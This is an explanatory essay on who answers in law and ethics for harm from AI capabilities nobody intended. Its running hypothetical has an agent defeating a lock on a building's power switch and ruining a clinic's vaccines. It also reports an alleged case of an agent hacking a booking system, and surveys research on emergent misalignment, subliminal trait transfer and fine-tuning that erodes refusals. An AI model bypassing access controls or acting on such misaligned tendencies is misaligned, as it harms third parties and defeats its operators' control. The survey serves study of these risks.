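# Responsibility for harms from AI capabilities that nobody intended to create

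## What is an unintended capability, and who might answer for it?

Responsibility for unintended AI capabilities is a topic in law and moral philosophy about which people or companies should answer for harm that an artificial intelligence system does through an ability nobody set out to give it. The problem exists because a modern AI system gets its abilities through training, rather than from engineers writing them one by one. The core of the system is a model, a large mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Its makers adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it does well on an enormous body of data. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes how companies first train a model on much of the text on the internet and then train it further to strengthen it. The resulting model can do many things that no one decided it should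 do.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose language model and releases it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. A software firm that serves building managers wants the model to write clear repair instructions, so it fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a smaller dataset, using ten years of repair tickets from electricians and heating technicians. A few of the thousands of tickets describe tricks that technicians use when a controller locks them out. A property company then builds the fine-tuned model into an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and connects it to the remote switches of an office block. One evening, the building manager asks the agent to cut the block's electricity use at night. The agent finds a circuit with a steady load, uses one of the technicians' tricks to get past the lock on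 its switch, and turns the circuit off. The circuit powers the vaccine refrigerators of a clinic on the ground floor, and by morning the vaccines are ruined.

Something similar has allegedly happened already, with much less at stake. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took someone else's place.

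### The parties and what each can know

| Party | In the example | Controls | Can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Authors and sellers of the training text and the tickets | What to hand over, sometimes on what terms | Little about later uses |
| Developer | Maker of the original model | Training, tests before release, the decision to publish weights | General strengths and known failures, but not who will use the model for what |
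| Modifier | The software firm | Choice of tickets, further training, tests of the result | Its own data, but little about the original training |
| Deployer | The property company | Tools, permissions, points where a human must approve | What the agent can reach, but little about why it acts as it does |
| Tool provider | Maker of the remote switches | Locks, access rights, logs | Weak points of the switches, but not which agents will connect |
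| User | The building manager | The request, and whether to watch | The building and the aim |
| Victim | The clinic | Almost nothing | Usually nothing until the harm |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in such a chain of companies has a complete picture of the system. They give three reasons why the firm at the end may be unaware of a risk. Companies earlier in the chain may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not know that they created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and first appear when someone uses the system. The clinic's loss came mainly from such an interaction, since neither the tickets nor the switches were dangerous alone.

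The people who create or store data may also not know what has become of it, according to *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025). *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the supply chain can add its own standing instructions to a model, often without the deployer or the user knowing.

"Chain" is a simplification. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and found that a network describes them better than a line. One company often fills several roles, and data from users flows back to the firms that train models. Their map omits private deals and its coverage is densest around the large model makers, so the real network is presumably more complex.

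### Capability, tendency and use

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to or knows that it can. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin say more precisely that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". (The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not assume that a model is an agent in the human sense.) On this account, the tuned model could get past a locked switch on the day the software firm finished training it, before anybody had connected it to one, though a test that didn't include a lock would not have revealed this.

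Harding and Sharadin also distinguish the model from the software around it and from what people can do with its help. Novices might use a model to write malicious software that the model could not write by itself. But they accept that the surrounding software can become so elaborate that the whole amounts to a new model. A lawyer for the developer would rely heavily on this distinction, since the property company's agent could switch off a refrigerator but the published model could not.

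*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's voluntary guide for makers of the most advanced models, lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. One of the propensities it lists is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. The Code also lists "affordances", such as access to tools and the degree of human oversight, as a source of risk.

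In the example, the capability was skill with locks, the tendency was readiness to use that skill when a lock was in the way, and the affordance was the live connection to the switches. The actual use was what happened that night. The vaccines would have stayed cold if any of the first three had been missing, and no single company supplied all three.

### Four states of mind

An unintended capability is one that no developer, modifier or deployer set out to produce. They may still have expected it, and in law their expectations can decide the case.

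Suppose the software firm had wanted a model that defeats locks, to sell to security testers. It would have intended the capability (though not any burglary that a customer committed with it). Suppose instead that the developer's own tests had shown skill at defeating access controls, and it released the model anyway because the same knowledge makes the model good at repairing them. That capability would be foreseen but unwanted. In American law, foresight can count as intention in extreme cases. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, that courts treat an actor who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain as if he had desired it. A developer with millions of users may be nearly certain that someone will be harmed, but it seems doubtful that the rule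 covers that case.

In the story as first told, the capability was most likely foreseeable but missed. Nobody at the software firm read the tickets with this danger in mind. Searching them for "override" would have turned up the tricks, and an afternoon of testing the model on a locked controller would have shown that it had learned them.

The capability would have been unforeseeable if the tickets had contained no tricks and the skill had emerged from two harmless datasets in a way that no test or published finding of the time would have led a careful firm to expect. Surprising experimental results suggest that such capabilities exist, although every published surprise makes the next one easier to foresee.

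Whether a danger was foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseeable depends on the party and the time. The developer may have foreseen a danger that the software firm missed and the building manager had no means of knowing about. A single bug report can make a previously unforeseeable danger foreseeable.

### What accountability is for, and the legal routes to it

The clinic wants to be paid for its vaccines. Other building owners would benefit if the companies took more care next time, and everyone who runs a similar agent would like to know what went wrong. Accountability therefore has to compensate, deter and establish facts, and these aims can conflict. Anyone able to pay can compensate the clinic, but deterrence works only on someone who could have acted differently. Deterrence is appealing because, as Axios explains, the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to look for risks before release.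 But the prospect of paying may also discourage the candour that fact-finding depends on. Ramakrishnan expects liability to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks.

The main legal tools come from tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. To win a negligence claim against the software firm, the clinic would have to show that a careful firm would have checked its tickets or tested its model.

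Under strict liability, the clinic could recover damages without proving that the defendant was careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if those courts see AI as socially useful.

Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers are responsible for harm caused by defective products. In US law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design, or its instructions and warnings. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will make it easier to bring such claims over commercial AI software.

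Each of these routes also requires causation, a link between what the defendant did or sold and the harm. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act (the "but for" test). Nearly every party in the example, including the building manager, is a cause of the harm under this test, so courts need further grounds for choosing among them.

All of this concerns compensation that the person harmed sues for after the event. Regulation sets duties in advance, and a public authority enforces them, if necessary with fines, which don't compensate the clinic. Ramakrishnan judges that the United States has so little advance regulation of the most capable models that tort law will largely govern them for now.

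### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can justly answer for what a learning machine does. The classic statement is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which discusses a Mars rover, an elevator system, a cancer-diagnosis program and a robot dog. In the elevator example, a system that has learned a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer objects that the system had altered its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted the failure. The argument runs roughly as follows.

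1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. Ordinary machines divide control neatly. The manufacturer answers when the machine departs from its specification, and the operator, who accepted the manual, answers when it does not.
3. The makers of learning machines do not write the machine's behaviour and cannot inspect it. In a neural network the information lies spread across the weights, and only tests bring it out.
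4. Such machines must go on learning in use, by trial and error, so their surroundings shape what they do and some errors are unavoidable.
5. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine knows more than the supervisor or acts too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
6. Society will not give these machines up.

Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. Victims could still be compensated, and he mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

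The third step has held up well. The fourth fits the clinic less well, since the tuned model's weights stayed fixed after the software firm finished tuning it. But the argument depends mostly on the first step, which Matthias applies to both moral and legal responsibility, and which is too strong for law. He concedes in a footnote that the elevator company might answer for selling such elevators without proper warnings, then sets the point aside, partly because there may have been no safer system to choose. Yet people still control whether to sell a system or wire it to a building's switches. In another footnote, he dismisses statistical knowledge on the grounds that if 97% of elevators run close to their best, that guarantees nothing about any one of them. That is true, but a company that expects 3% to perform badly knows enough to take precautions.

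Kim (2023) makes a related reply from within tort law in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*. Kim argues that AI systems mediate harm and that people keep the ability to reduce the risk. But the causal path between human conduct and harm runs through many people, which Kim finds difficult.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson asked whether each person's act was a cause of the outcome and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the easier answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole body collectively.

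One excuse that Thompson (2017) considers in *Designing Responsibility* is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The developer in the example could use it, since the software firm might have downloaded a rival's open-weight model instead. Thompson answers that if the excuse works for one party, it works for all the others, and then no one is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee a particular blunder does not excuse an executive if blunders of that kind were probable.

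Even so, Thompson accepts that a remainder is left over, because all the individual faults together can still look small beside the disaster. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the clinic's case looks fragmented. The software firm can answer for the unread tickets and the property company for letting the agent throw switches without approval, but neither fault alone resembles the destruction of a clinic's vaccines.

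Thompson proposes a forward-looking remedy: an organisation should appoint named overseers, independent and well informed, who must find and repair defects in its structure and who will be to blame if they fail to. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately declining to assign individual blame, arguing that an account without it guides later decision-makers badly. His remedy transfers poorly to AI because it relies on someone within the organisation having the authority to appoint an overseer. No one has that authority across a developer, a software firm and a property company that may never have spoken to one another. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes each boundary between organisations as an opportunity to push blame onto the next. An outside body, such as a court or a regulator, will probably have to assign the duties.

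### Liability without intention

Courts have long assigned legal duties without requiring that anyone meant harm, and Ayres and Balkin start from this practice. They argue that present AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention could let the people who use them escape responsibility. They propose treating AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and holding the humans and companies behind them responsible. The law already has two ways to assign responsibility without relying on actual intentions. It ascribes intentions to people regardless of what they had in mind, and it measures conduct against an outside standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would apply both to AI by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and by holding those who design, maintain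 and use it to reasonable care, or to a higher standard where the law already demands one of humans.

A company should not be able to reduce its duties by replacing a person with a program. If the property company had sent an employee who forced the lock, it could hardly have denied responsibility for the damage, and on this view it cannot deny responsibility just because it sent software instead.

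Ayres and Balkin would not ask what the defendant really intended, because they argue that rules about actual intention mostly protect human freedom. A newspaper, for example, would hold back from criticising a politician if every honest mistake were punishable. A program has no such freedom to lose. A better objection is that the companies that build programs might hold back, but a standard of reasonable care leaves them room to release useful systems.

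Ayres and Balkin say that when one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty depends on its role, but they do not say how to divide the damages. Their worked examples are defamation and copyright. Applying their view to ruined vaccines extends it, though easily, because tort law routinely covers physical damage. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) develop a similar approach further by listing factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a given legal purpose. They see no need to make the system a legal person.

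This mostly answers Matthias. It covers the developer who saw the danger in testing and released the model anyway, and the software firm that never looked. But reasonable care means care against foreseeable risks, and Reed and colleagues note that even responsibility for one's human agents and machines depends on foreseeability and the precautions taken. If nobody could have foreseen the skill with locks, and every company took reasonable care, the clinic would bear its own loss unless some form of strict liability applied.

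## How do dangerous capabilities arise without anyone planning them?

Whether anyone could have foreseen the agent's skill with locks depends on how such skills arise. In the clinic's case, the repair tickets contained the tricks, and the model learned them along with everything else. But experimenters have also produced dangerous behaviour by training models on data that would look harmless to any reader, or on a different subject. A model that nobody has altered since its release can also do more once someone connects it to a search engine or lets it try a hundred times.

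### Combining skills from separate sources

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text, and training on each source adjusts the same weights. If one document explains how a type of controller works and another, on a different site, contains a complaint about that controller's lock, the model may use both facts in an answer that appears in neither document.

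In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between well-known cities and one city identified only by a code. The model could then name the city as Paris without working through the distances in writing, although no single training example revealed the answer. The effect was unreliable, particularly in smaller models, but it means that a developer who deletes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

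Models can also combine skills in far too many ways to test. For *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues drew random sets of language skills, such as the use of metaphor, and asked models for a short text that showed all of them at once. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did reasonably well with sets of five. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, so the training text is very unlikely to have included an example of each. These skills were harmless, but a list of dangerous skills of the same length would contain just as many combinations.

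Developers nevertheless have a good deal of control over what a model is trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For another, an automatic filter first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. This excluded 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, it scored no better than chance when it could not compare the answer options side by side.

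The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on some 300 million tokens, over ten times what models with safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either. The same harmless training quickly undid "circuit breaking", a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

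The choice of data can therefore determine whether a model knows a subject at all, at least in models of this size. But the tests measured factual knowledge, and a model can know facts about a task without being able to carry it out. The filter also depended on the subject having a distinctive vocabulary. Skill with locks has no such vocabulary, and a filter strict enough to remove it would probably remove much of what makes a model useful to electricians.

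In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents with deliberately false biology into the training data, hoping to mislead the filtered models. Unexpectedly, this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on the tests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter is only useful if a person or program can recognise the dangerous documents. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case in which this seems impossible and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model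 on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. The student starts as a copy of the same original model as the teacher. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

Researchers still dispute why this happens. One explanation is that the words and numbers in a model's vocabulary are entangled, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. The lists of numbers would then carry a faint trace of the preference, which a student model with the same original weights would pick up.

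Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Their argument concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune that takes relatively little compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Leaving aside a scaling factor, it replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction that accompanied the question. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. After training, it mentioned them in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same instruction as the training,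 and in only 13% when the test used none.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the main point in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at a middling rank and instead grew stronger as the adapter got smaller. After training on 25,800 number lists, the student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, and the fully retrained student did so 3% of the time. Other common ways of keeping a student close to the original model also strengthened the transfer, as did adding more lists. The correction looks sound, because small adapters need larger steps to learn well. It also means that the choices a small software firm makes to save money, or to avoid disturbing the original model, can strengthen a hidden influence it has no reason to suspect.

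Feng and colleagues also tested a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary requests and a second model, told which preference to look for, removes answers that hint at it. The preference still passes to the student, but later investigators found that human readers and other models could often spot traces of it in this variant.

These experiments passed on preferences, which are propensities rather than capabilities, and none passed on a skill. Lists of numbers seem unlikely to teach a model to open a lock, but they could more plausibly make it willing to force one. The transfer is also strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, so a company that sells machine-written training data can't judge the danger without knowing which model its customer will train.

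### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also behaved badly outside programming, asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving harmful advice to users who had asked innocent questions. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned (at odds with human values), compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

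Control experiments by Betley and colleagues narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The broad change also failed to appear when the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. The flawed code was identical in that case, so the code alone can't be the cause. The researchers think the change comes from the malicious intent implied when an assistant puts a flaw in someone's program without telling them.

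The effect is real but less general than it first appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models twice each on insecure code and twice each on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both insecure-code runs. They also point out that the 20% figure came from eight questions that had been selected because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the original team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

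Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, using eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's score may be partly due to a loss of competence, and Qwen3.8's may be low partly because the adapters reached less of its unusual architecture than they did in the other models. A short test can also miss bad behaviour. The insecure-code data produced a score of zero on the original eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18.

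These studies' findings differ on how model size affects misalignment. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in more capable models, and Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only in models with over 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they could not have detected a threshold at 200 billion. Their most susceptible model had only 14 billion, so someone who modifies a small model can't assume it will be safe.

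Small features of the data also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Format changes like these cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly reports that evening out the lengths of the answers removed most of the immediate improvement that a handful of good examples had seemed to produce in misaligned models.

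A few bad repair tickets among thousands might not be enough to make a well-meaning firm's model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Most of the datasets that produce the effect are also at least partly artificial, unlike old repair records. The risk would be greater for a firm that trained a model mainly on records of technicians cutting corners.

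### Harmless training that weakens safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken that training. This effect of fine-tuning is less dramatic, but it is probably more important in practice because it needs no bad data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such models on standard collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and the models then complied with harmful requests more often.

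Others have since found the same in several families of open-weight models and with small adapters, according to *SafeTune* (2026). *DataShield* (2026) compared the internal activity of models before and after harmless fine-tuning and found that their tendency to comply had grown, while harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable. The cause therefore doesn't seem to be that the models can no longer tell the two apart.

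The effect of fine-tuning on a model's safety varies widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with versions that others had fine-tuned for medicine. On risky medical questions, the rate of unsafe responses was 1.6% for the original, 61.2% for a version called UltraMedical, and 4.8% for another medical version. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it was fine-tuned from, while three other medical models were less safe. The two studies used different tests and may have used different versions of UltraMedical. Either way, a good result on one safety test is poor evidence of how a model will do on another.

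Fine-tuning can weaken more than a model's refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version of the same model. When the researchers added a contradictory story to each of 28 cases that the fine-tuned version had judged correctly, it reversed its judgement in 14. The fine-tuned version also did worse than the original on every safety measure they tested.

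The clinic's loss could also have happened this way. The original model may already have been able to get past a lock because of its general training, and may have learned to refuse. Training on ten years of tickets in which every request gets a helpful answer could have weakened that refusal, even if no ticket mentioned a lock.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that a developer who modifies a model can unintentionally raise its risk, either by improving what it can do or by damaging its safety features. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat a modified model's output as the joint product of the original model and the changes. They suggest keeping an unmodified copy and repeating the harmful request on it. If the copy behaves well, the fault lies with the modifier or the way the model was used.

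That comparison is useful evidence of the step at which the bad behaviour appeared, but the experiments above show that it can mislead. When Domingues and colleagues gave eight models the same data, the effects ranged from a severe change to none. The original model's susceptibility therefore matters a great deal, and testing the unmodified copy won't reveal it.

### Tools, time and other agents

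A model's abilities can also grow while its weights stay fixed. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways of achieving this, including access to tools, better prompts and programs that break a task into steps. (They also included some fine-tuning that takes little computing power, though it does change the weights.) They compared the methods by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most methods it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty. These estimates apply to particular tests, so one can't multiply them together or assume they hold for a new task. But they showed early on that testing a model without these additions understates what a deployer can do with it.

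The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, for example, had learned almost nothing about the removed subject, yet they answered questions about it well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, although harmless training had easily undone it. No safeguard held when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model.

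Repeated attempts also make a model more likely to succeed. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open-weight model a set of real software faults to repair. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over a hundred attempts. Extra attempts are only useful if something can identify the successful ones. Automatic tests do this for software, and the agent at the office block would have been able to tell whether the switch had turned the circuit off.

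Several agents working together can do more than one agent alone. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a lead agent with helpers beat a single agent by 90% on the company's internal research tests. Much of the gain probably came from the agents doing more work rather than from cooperation. On a related test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the amount of text a system processed explained 80% of the variation in performance.

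Groups of agents can also fail in ways that single agents can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, where agents cooperate against people's interests. If the clinic had run its own agent to keep the refrigerators cold, that agent might have switched the circuit back on, and the two agents might have spent the night undoing each other's work. The paper also discusses "emergent agency", in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. The evidence for the risks it lists is uneven, and some of it comes from small experiments or from comparisons with markets and other human institutions.

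There is firmer evidence that testing models one at a time can miss what they can do together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. The pair completed harmful tasks that neither model would have completed alone. The study covered deliberate misuse, but agents that pass subtasks to one another could in principle complete a harmful task by accident, because each handles only a harmless-looking piece.

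### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do not grow gradually as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On three-digit addition, for instance, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score then rose steeply in larger versions. Developers would have less warning of a dangerous ability that emerged this way than of one that grew gradually.

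Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently, its score is *p*^10. As *p* climbs steadily with the size of the model, the score does something quite different:

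| Accuracy per token | Score on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the claimed jumps disappeared under measures that give credit for partly correct answers. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough measure.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve smoothly when the scoring gives partial credit. This is largely right, but harm may depend on getting every step right. If an agent needs ten correct steps to open the lock protecting a supply of vaccines, getting nine right doesn't ruin any of them. The all-or-nothing score is therefore the one that matters to the victim, and it does rise steeply. Someone who had measured the separate steps could have seen the rise coming, but they would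 have had to know which steps to measure, and therefore which danger to look for.

Such forecasts are still not routine. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to forecast a model's performance on particular tasks from its general skill at predicting text. A simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases, and apparently minor changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

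### What developers and modifiers can predict

Researchers have made more progress in predicting what fine-tuning will do. Li and colleagues used four datasets of harmful answers and 822 ordinary user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each question was from each dataset in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the dataset tended to get more malicious answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. For the same models without fine-tuning, it was −0.07. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards.

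This is an advance on 2025, when, as Betley and colleagues recall, their first results surprised even researchers in the field. But the method of Li and colleagues only predicts where misalignment will show up, given data already known to cause it, so the software firm could not have used it to discover that its tickets were a problem. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of an open-weight model have and customers of a closed one usually don't.

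Testing during training may be more practical. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and found that the models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, they could have stopped early with at least 90% of the task learned and no detectable misalignment. Betley and colleagues, working with a different model, had concluded that the coding skill and the misalignment developed too closely together for early stopping to help. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, so their result deserves more weight. However, they counted a copy as "safe" if it showed no statistically significant change, so they could have missed a small one.

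Statistics can help predict rare behaviour. A model that does something dangerous once in a million requests will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand requests, and will then do it about ten times in the first ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely a model was to misbehave on each of a limited number of test requests. It used the way the worst cases grew with the number of requests to forecast the worst cases at up to a thousand times the volume. This method requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance.

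Knowing that surprises will occur is very different from knowing which ones. By late 2026, firms have ample published warning that fine-tuning a model may weaken its safeguards, and that adding tools will let it do more than it could in its maker's tests. They have no reliable way to learn in advance that a particular agent will get past a particular lock on a particular night. The law may treat these two kinds of knowledge differently, but many precautions, such as having a person approve every switch, require only knowing that some surprise will occur.

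## Can a developer be at fault for a danger it did not foresee?

A developer can be negligent about a danger that nobody in the company thought of. Courts compare the company with a reasonably careful one in the same position, so failing to look for the danger is no excuse if a careful company would have looked.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements of a US negligence case. The defendant must have owed a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly. The breach must have been a cause of the harm in fact, and also a "proximate" cause, meaning that the harm is among the consequences the defendant should answer for (newer US texts call this the scope of liability). The claimant must also have suffered a kind of damage that negligence law compensates. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and scope, so the developer in the clinic's case can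 argue at three points that it could not have foreseen the skill with locks.

### Duty

Duty is the best place for a developer to argue that a danger was unforeseeable, because a judge decides it and can end the case before it reaches a jury. The leading American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have predicted harm to someone standing there. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, as part of proximate cause.

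According to Abungu, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Courts in most other states do. They usually examine the claimant's particular injury, but a handful ask only whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm. The developer would have a much better chance where the court examines the particular injury, because it almost certainly wasn't thinking about a clinic's refrigerators when it trained a language model.

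Abungu wants all courts that consider foreseeability at this stage to accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the details under breach and proximate cause. He argues that AI is unpredictable because of "abstraction choices", in which developers give up interpretability and control for better performance, and that their own design decisions shouldn't shield them from liability. This is convincing where a developer chooses to release an opaque model as an agent that works with little supervision. It is less convincing about the opacity itself, because nobody knows how to build a fully interpretable model that is equally capable. Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury, so the clinic would need a court to extend it to property.

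### The type of harm and its exact course

A defendant need not have foreseen exactly what happened, as long as the type of harm was foreseeable. Much then depends on how a court describes that type of harm.

In 1951, the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held in 1961 that the company operating the ship was not liable for the fire. The company could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf's slipways, but the trial judge had found that it could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

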